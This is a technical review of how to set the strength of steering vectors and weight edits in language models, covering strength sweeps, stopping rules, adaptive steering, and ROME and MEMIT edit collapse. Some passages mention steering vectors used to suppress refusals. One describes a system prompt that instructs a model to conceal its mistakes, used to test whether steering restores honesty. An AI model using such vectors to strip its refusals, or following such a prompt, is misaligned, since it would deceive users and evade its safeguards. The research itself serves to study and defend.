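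The same α is stronger relative to the residual stream where the stream's norm is smaller, as it is at generated tokens in Qwen3-1.7B. Steering only the answer is therefore not always a weaker intervention, and researchers who change which token positions they steer need to repeat the sweep over α.

The model predicts the first token of its answer from the last position of the prompt, so a program that starts steering at the first generated token leaves that prediction unchanged. This matters for a vector meant to prevent refusals, because a refusal often begins with the first word. Steering the last prompt position as well avoids the problem.

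Morise tested whether the vector must be added at every generated token. It fed Llama 3.1-8B a prepared text, added the vector at a single token after layer 16, and compared the activations with those typical of the target questions. The later layers shifted at that token, but layer 16 showed almost no effect at the next one. Morise concludes that steering has to continue throughout the answer. The measurement can't show this, though it may well be true, because layer 16 reads earlier positions as they were before the vector was added. The vector could therefore affect layer 16 at the next token only by changing a token in the text. An effect that persists through attention would appear only in later layers.

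### Building and scaling the vector

A vector built from too few examples does more damage at the same strength, because α multiplies the noise in it along with the intended direction. Hao and colleagues measured the change in MMLU scores at α = 2 for vectors built from different numbers of contrasting examples:

| Examples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
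| 13 | +3.6% | −9.3% |
| 55 | +3.2% | −7.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

Adding examples beyond 80 to 100 brought little benefit. Tuning the strength α of a vector built from one pair therefore partly compensates for noise that more examples would have removed.

The vector then needs a standard length. One choice is the typical length of the residual stream's activations, which makes α the size of the intervention relative to them. Herbster and colleagues instead train a classifier to distinguish activations for answers that show a trait from activations for answers that don't. They use the direction the classifier finds and set the vector's length to the distance between the two groups' averages along it. If the trait is honesty, α = 1 moves the average activation for dishonest answers to the average for honest answers along that direction.

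This unit gives a rough idea of the strength at which the intended effect should begin, while the relative size is a better guide to how large a disturbance reaches the later layers. Neither predicts the strength at which the output becomes repetitive and ignores the prompt, but reporting both lets other researchers reproduce the setting.

### Running the sweep

A first sweep can double the strength at each step, for example from 2.5% to 80% of the residual stream's norm, with both positive and negative α as well as α = 0. A finer sweep then covers the range where the output changes.

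The cross-entropy increase grows with α² at small strengths, so one early measurement gives a first guess at the α where the increase will reach a chosen limit. If the increase is 0.02 at α = 2, it should reach a limit of 0.1 at α = 2 × √5, or about 4.5. This guess can't replace the sweep, because the relation holds only near α = 0.

The temperature, maximum length and other decoding settings should stay the same throughout the sweep, or their effects will mix with those of α. Hao and colleagues always took the most probable token, which makes the results reproducible but encourages loops even in unsteered models. The output may therefore break down at a lower α than it would with the sampling that users get, so it is safer to run the sweep with the settings planned for actual use.

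Testing negative strengths as well as positive ones helps to distinguish the vector's intended effect from damage to the output. If a trait score rises at both +5 and −5, broken text is probably causing the rise. A falling score is also ambiguous. In the 8B model, Hao and colleagues found that the share of answers matching the intended behaviour rose for strengths between 0 and +2 and fell at every other strength they tested. Below zero, the fall could mean that the vector had suppressed the behaviour, but at high positive strengths the model was breaking down.

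Finding α* requires checking for context loss during the sweep, for example with the prompt-swap test, and recording how much probability the top few tokens hold. Neither measure has an established threshold. Some prompts fail at lower strengths than others, so it makes sense to set α* by the most fragile ones, for instance at the strength where 5 prompts in 100 have failed. α* is still only an upper limit for the search, because quality usually declines at lower strengths.

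The test prompts should resemble those the model will receive, because a vector with a usable range of strengths on one kind of prompt may have none on another. Hao and colleagues built vectors from multiple-choice questions and tested them on 540 new questions written to resemble what users ask. No strength clearly improved the combined score for behaviour and coherence on the new questions, although the same vectors had worked on held-out questions of the original kind.

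The last step, measuring again on new prompts, corrects for luck in picking the highest score. Suppose ten strengths all produce the trait in half of the answers, and a researcher tests each on 30 prompts. The highest of the ten measured rates will average about 64%, purely by chance.

### Four rules for where to stop

The simplest rule is to scale the vector until cross-entropy rises by a fixed amount. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, scaled each vector until the cross-entropy was 0.5 above that of the unsteered model, which multiplies the perplexity by 1.65. They needed comparable strengths for 50,000 vectors, which they used to train a predictor of how a vector changes the features in a model's output. The rule suits that purpose because it gives a smaller α to directions that disturb the model more, and it doesn't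 require generating text or using a judge.

A cross-entropy limit is a poor way to choose a strength for use because it ignores whether the vector works. When Chalnev and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2-2B write about London, two of their three kinds of vector produced no mention of the city even at high strengths. A cross-entropy limit would still have returned a strength for both. There is also no evidence that a limit of 0.5 separates acceptable text from unacceptable text.

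Chalnev and colleagues evaluated steering by multiplying a behaviour score by a coherence score. At each strength, the model continued "I think" 256 times, GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations, and the average ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Without steering, the behaviour score for London was 0 and the coherence score was 0.64, so the product was 0. With their own vectors, which aim to raise one feature and leave the others alone, the behaviour score for London climbed above 0.9 as the strength increased, while the score for weddings peaked at about 0.75 and then fell. The best product was 0.54 for both topics.

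Multiplying the behaviour score by the coherence score favours strengths at which neither is close to zero, but a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. A behaviour score of 0.9 with a coherence score of 0.6 gives 0.54, as does the reverse, although many users would accept only one of these. Multiplying averages can also give a score above zero when every answer is unusable. If half the answers are on topic but garbled and the other half are fluent but off topic, both averages are 0.5 and the product is 0.25. Multiplying the two ratings for each answer before averaging gives the correct result, zero.

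Neither version detects a loss of variety. At strengths above 160, well past the best strength, the London vector made the model write only about London fashion shows and art exhibitions.

A harmonic mean is stricter about weak scores. Xu and colleagues use it on AxBench, where a judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f):

H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

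Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. Rating instruction-following separately is useful because steered text can be fluent and on topic without doing what the user asked. But a good answer without the concept scores 0, just like gibberish, so researchers can't tell from a low score whether to raise or lower α. Also, an answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 still scores 1.2, or 60% of the maximum, even though it is only partly fluent and only partly follows the instruction.

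The fourth rule is to set a minimum output quality and choose the strength that has the largest effect while meeting it. This rule is the closest to the second step of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Morise rated fluency and format together from 0 to 5 and reported the best result with an average rating of at least 4.5 for Llama and 4.9 for Gemma. The choice of minimum greatly affects the reported result. In Llama, steering towards questions about causes succeeded in about 70% of cases at the most effective strength, but in only 44% at strengths that met the 4.5 minimum.

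An average score can also hide broken answers. If 20 of 200 answers score 0 and the other 180 score the maximum of 5, the average is still 4.5. With an average of 4.9, at most 4 of the 200 could score 0. A limit on the share of broken answers would control the problem directly.

Herbster and colleagues require the steered model to keep at least 90% of the coherence that the unsteered model has with a well-behaved system prompt. This relative minimum transfers better between models than a fixed score. However, their judge rates only fluency, structure and grammar, so a well-written answer to a different question would pass. Any minimum also ignores differences in quality above it, which favours strengths that barely pass, some of them only by chance.

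For most uses, setting a minimum output quality is the best of the four rules, because it makes explicit how much damage is acceptable. It works better with a limit on broken answers and a check for variety. Measuring cross-entropy first can narrow the range of strengths to consider.

### The owl-and-hawk sweep in Gemma 3

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, plots a steering vector's effect and the damage it does together over a range of strengths, using a small experiment. The test question was "What type of bird is a caracara?", and the correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the activation at "owl" in a sentence calling the caracara an owl, minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence calling it a hawk. At each strength, the experiment measured the share of answers containing "owl" and the share of five simple Python questions that steering caused the model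 to get wrong. The post defines the usable range as the strengths at which the share of "owl" answers is higher than the share of Python questions the model got wrong because of steering.

The following invented figures show how to read such a sweep:

| α | Answers with "owl" | Python questions solved | "Owl" share minus coding loss | "Owl" share × coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
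| 2 | 20% | 5 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 70% | 4 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 95% | 2 of 5 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

By the post's definition, the usable range runs from α = 2 to α = 4. That is generous, since at α = 4 the model no longer solves three of the five coding questions it originally solved. The product is highest at α = 3. A rule that requires 90% of the original coding score allows only α = 2, where the effect is 20%. If the model had solved one more question at α = 3, the rule would have chosen that strength, where the effect is 70%.

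Five questions can detect total collapse, but they are too few to detect the gradual loss of ability that determines the highest usable strength. A model that can solve 80% of such questions will get all five right about a third of the time. A perfect score on five questions is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55% (the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound). A perfect score on 100 questions would raise that bound to 97%.

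### Does the range shrink in larger models?

In the Gemma 3 experiment, the usable range shrank as model size increased, and the larger models had none because they became incoherent before they called the caracara an owl. The post repeated the test on the three smaller models with questions about a planet and a capital city, this time using vectors that subtracted the correct answer. The range again shrank with size, although the planet question was easier to steer than the others.

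Even a crude test can detect the difference between incoherent output and no effect at all, but it is less clear what that difference implies about model size. Each vector came from a single pair of words, and in Hao and colleagues' experiments, vectors from a single example harmed the 70B model about twice as much as the 8B model. The larger Gemma models may therefore have been more sensitive to a noisy vector. Another possible explanation, suggested in the post, is that larger models store facts more redundantly and that a specific false fact is an unusually hard target.

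Hao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that their larger model tolerated stronger steering. Steering worked for strengths from 0 to +2 in the 8B model and from 0 to +6 in the 70B model, and coherence fell more slowly in the 70B model. But they multiplied raw difference vectors, whose size relative to the residual stream may differ between the models. They describe the 70B curve as a horizontally stretched version of the 8B curve, and a difference in relative vector size would produce the same stretching. At a strength of α = 2, the 70B model also lost MMLU accuracy with every vector in the paper's table, while the 8B model gained slightly when its vector was computed from enough examples.

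Neither experiment establishes how the usable range of strengths depends on model size. Herbster and colleagues found usable strengths for honesty and compassion in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, so steering can work in large models. However, restoring honesty is a different task from making a model believe something false. A comparison that could settle how size affects the range would use the same target in every model, vectors from about 100 examples, relative strengths and a much longer test of ability.

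### Adapting the strength to the prompt or the token

In the earlier three-word example, a strength of about 0.6 makes "joy" as likely for one prompt as a strength of 2 does for the other. Because of such differences, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting α to the prompt, but they leave finding a rule for this to future work.

Herbster and colleagues adapt the intervention to each token instead. For a unit-length steering direction v̂, they compute the projection ρ = h·v̂, which measures how far the activation h already points towards the trait. Their classifier gives a boundary m between activations with and without the trait. They leave h unchanged if ρ is at or above m, and otherwise adjust it with one of two methods.

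Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the activation to a fixed target:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂, where s = μ₊ + ασ₊

Here μ₊ and σ₊ are the average and standard deviation of ρ for answers that show the trait. The strength α now sets how far beyond the average the target lies, so α = 0 still changes the activation.

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects the activation across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

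Suppose ρ averages 2 without the trait and 8 with it, and the boundary is 5. Each method then gives these projections:

| ρ before steering | Plain addition, α = 1 | StTP, α = 0 | StMP, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4.9 | 10.9 | 8 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 | 9 |

All three methods treat the activation that clearly lacks the trait in the same way. But plain addition also pushes the activations that already have the trait far beyond the usual values, which the targeted methods avoid.

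The experiments used a malicious system prompt instructing the model to conceal its own mistakes or be dismissive towards people in distress, and tested whether the vector could restore honesty or compassion. A judge model rated both the trait and coherence from 0 to 100. In Llama, all three methods did about equally well at their best settings, with honesty scores of roughly 62 to 77, compassion scores of roughly 71 to 78, and coherence scores between 87 and 95.

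Plain addition lowered the scores on MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers, even at the strength chosen for it, and at higher strengths the scores collapsed. StMP preserved ability best, and StTP also preserved it except when steering Llama towards honesty. Herbster and colleagues explain that Llama's activations on ordinary text often lie near or below the honesty boundary, so StTP changes them even though nothing is wrong. Judging by the table, StMP may do better because it barely moves activations that are just below the boundary, while StTP still moves them a long way.

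The targeted methods also worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than plain addition, which was more sensitive to small changes in either. This is the most direct evidence that a method can widen the usable range, though it comes from two traits in two models.

The methods differed more in longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 five-turn conversations about honesty and 40 ten-turn conversations with a distressed user. Llama repeated the most text from earlier turns under plain addition and the least under StMP. With the distressed user, coherence also declined from turn to turn under plain addition but held steady under the targeted methods. A strength that passes a single-turn sweep can be too high for a chatbot, so a chatbot's sweep should include whole conversations.

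### Training the vector with SPLIT

SPLIT, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps the intervention a plain addition but trains the vector instead of averaging activations. Training uses the same kind of answer pairs as the preference measure. With L₊ and L₋ again for the negative log-probabilities of the two answers, it minimises

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both answers probable, to protect the model's general ability to answer. The last term penalises the vector until the trait answer leads by a margin θ. If the lead is 2.5, the penalty is 0.5γ with a margin of 3 and zero with a margin of 2. Once the lead reaches the margin, the last term stops pushing the preference further at the expense of the other two. The constants λ₊, λ₋ and γ weight the three terms.

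Xu and colleagues compared SPLIT with plain difference vectors and two other ways to train a vector: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and RePS, an earlier objective based on preferences. These are the AxBench results, all on scales from 0 to 2:

| Vector | Gemma-2-9B, concept | Gemma-2-9B, harmonic mean | Qwen-2.5-7B, concept | Qwen-2.5-7B, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 0.495 | 0.450 | 0.471 |
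| Difference of averages | 1.163 | 1.055 | 0.950 | 0.995 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.700 | 1.449 | 1.575 | 1.580 |
| RePS | 1.700 | 1.555 | 1.738 | 1.641 |
| SPLIT | 1.850 | 1.648 | 1.813 | 1.650 |

SPLIT clearly beats the plain difference vector, which is computed by averaging. The gap is wider on a test of psychopathic personality traits than on AxBench, with 99% accuracy against 53% in Gemma and 98% against 55% in Qwen. But most of the improvement on AxBench comes from training the vector at all, since the other two trained methods also do far better than averaging.

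The advantage over RePS is small. The 0.009 difference in Qwen's harmonic mean amounts to less than one rating point across all 80 AxBench answers. Xu and colleagues call the improvements "sometimes incremental".

These scores also come from strengths fixed in advance, so they show that a trained vector can have more effect with less damage at a particular strength, but not that its usable range is wider. Testing the range would require increasing each vector's strength until the output becomes repetitive and ignores the prompt, with strength measured relative to the size of the residual stream.

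## How to keep a weight edit within safe limits

When α scales a weight edit, the same α changes the model by different amounts on different inputs. For a weight difference ΔW, the relative size of the addition at one token is

η(x) = |α| · ‖ΔWx‖ / ‖h‖

where x is the input to the edited matrix and h is the residual stream that receives its output. An average over ordinary text can hide the tokens that matter. If 99 tokens in 100 receive an addition of 2% and the last receives one of 300%, the average is only 5%. The largest values of η, on ordinary text and on the prompts that the edit targets, are a better guide to whether α is too high. A weight edit also needs testing on a wider range of prompts than a steering vector, since the curves fitted to weight changes in *Why Steering Works* often failed on new questions.

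### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, build a weight difference from two fine-tuned copies of a model. They have the model answer simple questions under a system prompt that asks for a trait, such as sycophancy, and again under one that asks for the opposite. They then fine-tune one copy on each set of answers, using LoRA and leaving out the system prompts. Subtracting the weights of the second copy from those of the first gives the direction to add:

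W′ = W + α(W₊ − W₋)

The subtraction should cancel whatever both copies learned, such as the style of the questions, and keep what distinguishes the trait from its opposite. Unlike an ordinary weight difference, even at α = 1 this one gives weights that no training run produced, so there is no particular reason to assume α = 1 is safe.

Fierro and Roger report that weight steering often generalises further than activation steering. On sycophancy tests that differed from the training questions, it did better than steering vectors, especially at changing what an answer claimed rather than only its tone. In another experiment, they took a model that had learned from arithmetic problems never to refuse and tried to make it refuse harmful questions worded like those problems. Weight steering worked, but a steering vector built from the same examples of refusals did not.

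These results give little evidence of how high α can go. Fierro and Roger measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests and compared weight steering with only one family of steering vectors. Their explanation is that the method works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model responds to the change almost linearly, but this explanation gets weaker as α grows.

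A reader who tried weight steering on a 0.6-billion-parameter model commented under Fierro and Roger's post that the effect rose steadily with strength and the text stayed coherent over a wide range. Weight steering scored 19.03 on a measure of how selectively it changed moral judgements, against 17.36 for a carefully written prompt, but eight methods that act on activations scored higher. The reader planned to choose α by letting KL divergence rise to 1.0, which would make weight differences of different lengths comparable. The reader had not yet run that version, and the figures in the comment came from another calibration, so this anecdote about one small model does not test the KL rule.

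### A sweep that ends in refusing everything

A published sweep of contrastive weight steering comes from Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. They wanted a model to refuse one category of request, such as medical advice, and still answer harmless ones. For each category they trained one copy to refuse those requests and another to comply with them, then scaled the difference. These are the shares of 500 test prompts that Gemma-3-4B-IT refused:

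| α | Medical requests | Harmless requests, same edit | Sexual requests | Harmless requests, same edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 47.8% | 0.8% |
| 1.0 | 47.2% | 4.2% | 83.0% | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 89.0% | 40.2% | 99.0% | 32.2% |
| 2.0 | 99.0% | 89.2% | 100% | 82.0% |
| 2.5 | 99.8% | 96.8% | 100% | 95.0% |

At α = 2.5, the model refuses nearly every prompt, so whether it answers hardly depends on what the prompt asks. This is a form of context loss, though each answer may still be fluent. The sweep doesn't show whether the text also became repetitive, because Kasliwal and colleagues counted refusals in answers of at most 50 tokens.

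In log-odds, the medical edit's refusal rate on harmless prompts climbs fairly evenly across the five non-zero strengths (−5.1, −3.1, −0.4, 2.1 and 3.4), although the paper describes the jump between α = 1.0 and α = 1.5 as a cliff. The earlier rise from 0.6% at α = 0.5 to 4.2% at α = 1.0 looks minor but is sevenfold. A straight line through those two points in log-odds predicts a rate of 24% at α = 1.5. The true rate was 40%, so the prediction was too low, but even 24% would have been a reason not to raise α that far.

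The sweep has no points between 1.0 and 1.5, where the best strength for the medical edit may lie. Kasliwal and colleagues nevertheless used α = 1.5 in every category when they compared this version with their own method, which exaggerates the difference between the two. For sexual requests, the model refused 83.0% of the targeted prompts and 3.6% of the harmless ones with this version at α = 1.0, and 74.2% and 3.2% with their method.

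Their method restricts training to a circuit, a small set of components that matter most for a behaviour. They rank the output channels of the feed-forward networks by how much each contributes to the difference between refusing and complying, and allow training to change only the top 15% or 20%. They then try a range of strengths α and choose the one that makes the model refuse the most targeted requests while refusing fewer than 10% of harmless ones, or 15% for the medical and legal categories. The chosen strengths differed widely between models and categories. The table compares them with the strengths chosen when training could change all the output channels.

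| Model | α, circuit only | α, all output channels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.0–2.5 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.0–2.5 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0–3.0 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.6–3.6 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.5 | 0.26–0.5 |

α multiplies the length of a weight difference, which depends on the learning rate, the amount of training and how many weights could change. The higher numbers in the circuit column therefore don't mean that those edits were stronger. For Gemma-3-4B, the paper gives 2.5 in one place and 1.3 to 1.6 in another.

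Restricting the edit helped in some cases. With the circuit edit for crime, Llama-3.1-8B refused 83.6% of targeted requests and 2.6% of harmless ones. When training could change all the output channels, it refused 86.0% and 15.4%. But a limit on refusals does not prevent other damage to the model. The edit against sexual content left the same model's MMLU score within a point of the original, while its score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 73.9% to 65.4%.

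Kasliwal and colleagues also fine-tuned models on refusals alone, which corresponds to α = 1 with no second copy to subtract. Across 30 combinations of model and category, these models refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless requests, so weights that come straight from training can also be unusable.

### What a very large rank-one edit does

The normalisation argument implies that a very large rank-one edit would make the residual stream point along u or −u wherever the input matches the key k. Later layers then couldn't distinguish the matching positions, even if one belonged to a question about geography and another to a recipe. These effects are deduced from the argument and are not experimental results.

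As an edit gets stronger, positions that match its key poorly keep their own content for longer, and attention can still carry information from them to other positions. This protection is limited because a match is rarely exactly zero. Two random vectors with 10,000 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.01, positive or negative. Suppose an edit adds a vector half as long as the stream at a token that matches the key perfectly. A token with the same input length that matches only by chance then receives an addition of 0.5% of the stream's length, which is harmless. If the edit were 1,000 times larger, that addition would be five times as long as the stream, and the edit would break the model on nearly every text, not just on prompts about its subject. Real inputs have patterns in common, so many would match the key better than a random vector does and fail at smaller edit sizes.

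A full-rank weight difference ΔW can preserve some of the prompt's influence on the output, but how much depends on how evenly ΔW acts on different directions. Suppose ΔW multiplies one input direction by 10 and a perpendicular one by 1, and sends them to perpendicular outputs. An input with equal amounts of both then produces an output only about 6 degrees from that of the first direction alone, so the edit behaves almost like a rank-one edit. Full rank reduces the risk that the output ignores the prompt, but output that varies with the prompt can still be nonsense.

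### How ROME can make a single edit enormous

Methods that insert facts usually have no α for the user to set. ROME treats the last matrix W of a feed-forward network as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the network's internal activation at the subject of the fact, such as "Vanderbilt University". ROME searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that k produces v:

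W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it makes the edit change the outputs for those keys as little as possible. The product of the last factor with k equals the denominator, so W′k is exactly v. The size of the edit therefore depends on the length of v − Wk and on the denominator.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-J could no longer write coherent text after the editing method ROME inserted the claim that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. They edited the model separately with each fact in CounterFact, a collection of false facts for testing editors, and found that the 30 edited models with the highest perplexity scored close to chance on three benchmarks. Single ROME edits from CounterFact also caused collapse in GPT-2-XL and Llama2-7b, but edits from ZsRE, another standard test set, caused none in GPT-J.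 When the researchers applied the most troublesome facts one after another, the model collapsed within a few dozen edits with nearly every combination of editor and model.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the problem to the original code. To make an edit work in varied contexts, ROME averages the key over several versions of the prompt with random text in front. The code used this average k in some parts of the formula and the key of the plain prompt, k°, in others:

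W′ = W + (v − Wk°)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

The denominator is always positive when the same key is used in both places, and it is small only if that key is short, but with two different keys it can be close to zero or negative even when both are long. For example, if C is the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and k° = (0.001, 1), the denominator is 0.001, whereas using k in both places would give 1.

The plain prompt still produces exactly v, because the weak match between k° and k cancels the factor of 1,000. But an input equal to k, which represents the same subject with other text before it, receives 1,000 times the intended change. This edit would therefore pass a test that used only the plain prompt.

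Gupta and colleagues call such cases disabling edits. In their example, the edited model repeats a single word. The norm of the update separated these edits from normal ones, which clustered together. A correction called r-ROME, which uses the averaged key throughout, made the updates orders of magnitude smaller. After 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J, the new fact was more probable than the old one in 97.9% of cases with r-ROME and 62.4% with the original code. Gupta and colleagues say that even with r-ROME, update norms grew and performance declined as edits accumulated.

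The fault was still easy to trigger in 2026. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, tried three new edits on GPT2-XL through EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods. Earlier research had found that collapse occurs when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, and they chose their cases to test this:

| Edit | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Sri Lanka is located to the south of" → Australia | Several tokens, at the start | Perplexity almost unchanged |
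| "The capital of Germany is" → Paris | One token, in the middle | Perplexity normal |
| "China is located on the continent of" → Antarctica | One token, at the start | Perplexity 50 times as high |

In the China edit, the denominator and the norm of the update were both about three orders of magnitude outside their normal ranges. The position matters because the first token of a text has nothing before it to attend to, so putting random text in front changes its activation far more than a later token's. As a result, k and k° can differ greatly. Three edits are too few to show how common the failure is, but they suggest that the library's version of ROME still mixed the two keys two years after Gupta and colleagues published the correction.

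Edits of normal size also change the model's intermediate predictions. Before any edit, GPT2-XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and a related token first entered the ten most likely candidates at layer 39 of 48. After Benz and colleagues changed the answer to "Germany", that word was already the most likely candidate at layer 24. This is only one example, but it fits the idea that an inserted value pushes the residual stream strongly in one direction before the later layers have had their usual effect.

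### Why the norm grows over a long series of edits

Correcting the keys prevents sudden collapse, but damage can still accumulate over hundreds of edits that each look normal. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, tracked the edited layer of GPT2-XL through a series of edits. The sum of the absolute values of its weights rose by 317% with ROME and by 61% with MEMIT. In fine-tuning, the largest change in any layer they checked was 0.27%.

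The explanation that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, propose for this growth is a feedback loop. Their derivation sets C to the identity matrix, so that edit n changes the matrix by (v_new − v_old)kᵀ / ‖k‖², where v_old = W_{n−1}k is the value that the matrix returned for this key before the edit. Let ‖W‖² be the sum of the squared entries of W. Expanding the square of the edited matrix gives

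‖W_n‖² = ‖W_{n−1}‖² + (2(v_new − v_old)·v_old + ‖v_new − v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

and the terms in brackets simplify to

‖W_n‖² = ‖W_{n−1}‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The squared norm therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. This much is exact. To find out how fast it grows, Liu and colleagues measured the values during editing, and found that the average squared lengths of both rose roughly in a straight line with ‖W‖². The slope s_new for new values was steeper than the slope s_old for old ones. Since the length of the keys hardly changed, each edit multiplies the expected squared norm by about

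R = 1 + K(s_new − s_old)

apart from a constant term, where K is the average of 1/‖k‖². Because R is greater than 1, the growth is exponential. If R were 1.01, for example, and the constant term were negligible, the norm itself would be 1.6 times its original size after 100 edits, 12 times after 500 and 145 times after 1,000.

The exponential growth does not follow from the editing formula alone, because the steeper slope is an observation. A plausible explanation is that later layers depend only on the direction of the residual stream. If earlier edits have made the layer's output longer, a new edit needs a longer addition to turn the stream by the same angle. During editing with MEMIT, the measured norms of Llama 3 8B and GPT-J followed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale.

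### Fixing the length of each inserted value

To break the loop, Liu and colleagues rescale every new value to a fixed length τ before writing it into the matrix:

v_new ← τ · v_new / ‖v_new‖

They obtain τ from trial edits on the unmodified model, as the root mean square length of the values that these edits produce. With this length fixed, the same recursion becomes

‖W_n‖² ≈ (1 − K s_old)‖W_{n−1}‖² + K(τ² − b_old)

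where b_old is the constant in the straight-line fit for old values. If K s_old is between 0 and 1, the squared norm settles at (τ² − b_old) / s_old instead of growing without limit. A larger matrix now returns longer old values, and replacing a long value with one of length τ shrinks the matrix.

The typical length used as the anchor has to be measured on the model being edited, because it varies widely between models. It was about 5.3 in Llama 3 8B and 63 in GPT-J. Liu and colleagues estimated it from 1,000 trial edits, which took about eight minutes on one graphics processor for Llama. With 100 trial edits, the estimate was only 0.5% lower.

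They define collapse as the first checkpoint at which a combined score falls to 60 or below. The score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the model prefers the new fact to the old one, how often it does so when the question is reworded, and how often it keeps the correct answer for a neighbouring subject. In Llama 3 8B, collapse came at these points:

| Editor | Without anchoring | With anchoring |
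|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 edits | 1,500 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | None in the full series of 20,877 |

PRUNE and RECT limit the size of each change to the weights, and AlphaEdit removes the parts of a change that would affect existing knowledge. According to Liu and colleagues, limiting the change isn't enough to stop the feedback, because the value vector that the edit writes can keep getting longer.

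The threshold of 60 is a late alarm. Each of the three percentages compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model with no idea which is right would score about 50 on all of them. The results for Llama after the full series show why the separate figures matter:

| Version | New fact preferred | Same, reworded | Neighbouring facts kept | N-gram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% | 569 |
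| MEMIT | 51.0% | 51.0% | 49.1% | 244 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 555 |
| AlphaEdit with anchoring | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% | 620 |

Liu and colleagues report no clear degradation with anchoring, but the model keeps only 60% of neighbouring facts, compared with 90% before editing and about 50% for guessing. An edit can therefore avoid collapse and still damage the rest of the model. The low entropy with MEMIT indicates heavy repetition. In GPT-J, MEMIT also reduced the model to guessing, but entropy fell only from 622 to 510, so a test for repetition alone would have shown the damage less clearly.

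Anchoring doesn't seem to work by weakening the edits. When Liu and colleagues applied each of 1,000 edits separately to the original model, anchoring left MEMIT's success rate unchanged. Among the quarter of edits that anchoring shortened most, the success rate dropped by 0.8 percentage points. Anchoring suppressed the rapid growth of the norm, but for three of the four editors it only postponed collapse, so something other than the norm must have contributed to those later collapses.

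### Damage to the strongest directions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, argue that the direction of the changes is what breaks the model. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each piece of a weight matrix's singular value decomposition responds to one input direction v_i and produces output along one direction u_i, scaled by its singular value σ_i. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt feed-forward matrices in Llama 3 8B from only the strongest pieces, which made up 5% of the sum of all singular values. The model kept about 63% of its original performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

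One test added random changes of equal norm to different groups of directions in the weights. Changes to the strongest input directions sharply reduced the model's performance, while changes to the weakest had little effect. But equal changes to the weights can change the activations by different amounts. If ordinary inputs lie mostly along the strong input directions, a change there also moves the output further. A second version of the test avoided this problem by grouping the output directions instead, so for a given input, the random change to the output had the same expected size in every group. This version showed a similar trend, which is better evidence that some directions are more fragile than others.

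Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the same model with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and GLUE scores both fell rapidly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. The strongest directions in the edited matrices gradually rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the original ones. However, the overall similarity between the strongest parts of the edited and original matrices dropped sharply only after about round 15, so monitoring it would have given a warning some 500 edits too late. The delay also makes it harder to argue that the loss of similarity caused the first decline, although the gradual rotation may have begun early enough to do so.

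The REVIVE filter expresses each update in terms of the original matrix's singular directions and deletes every part that reads from or writes to a protected direction. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B in rounds of 100, MEMIT with REVIVE had a success rate of 83%, whereas ordinary MEMIT had degraded rapidly. The filter may also delete part of what an edit needs, so the edited matrix may not map the key to exactly the intended value.

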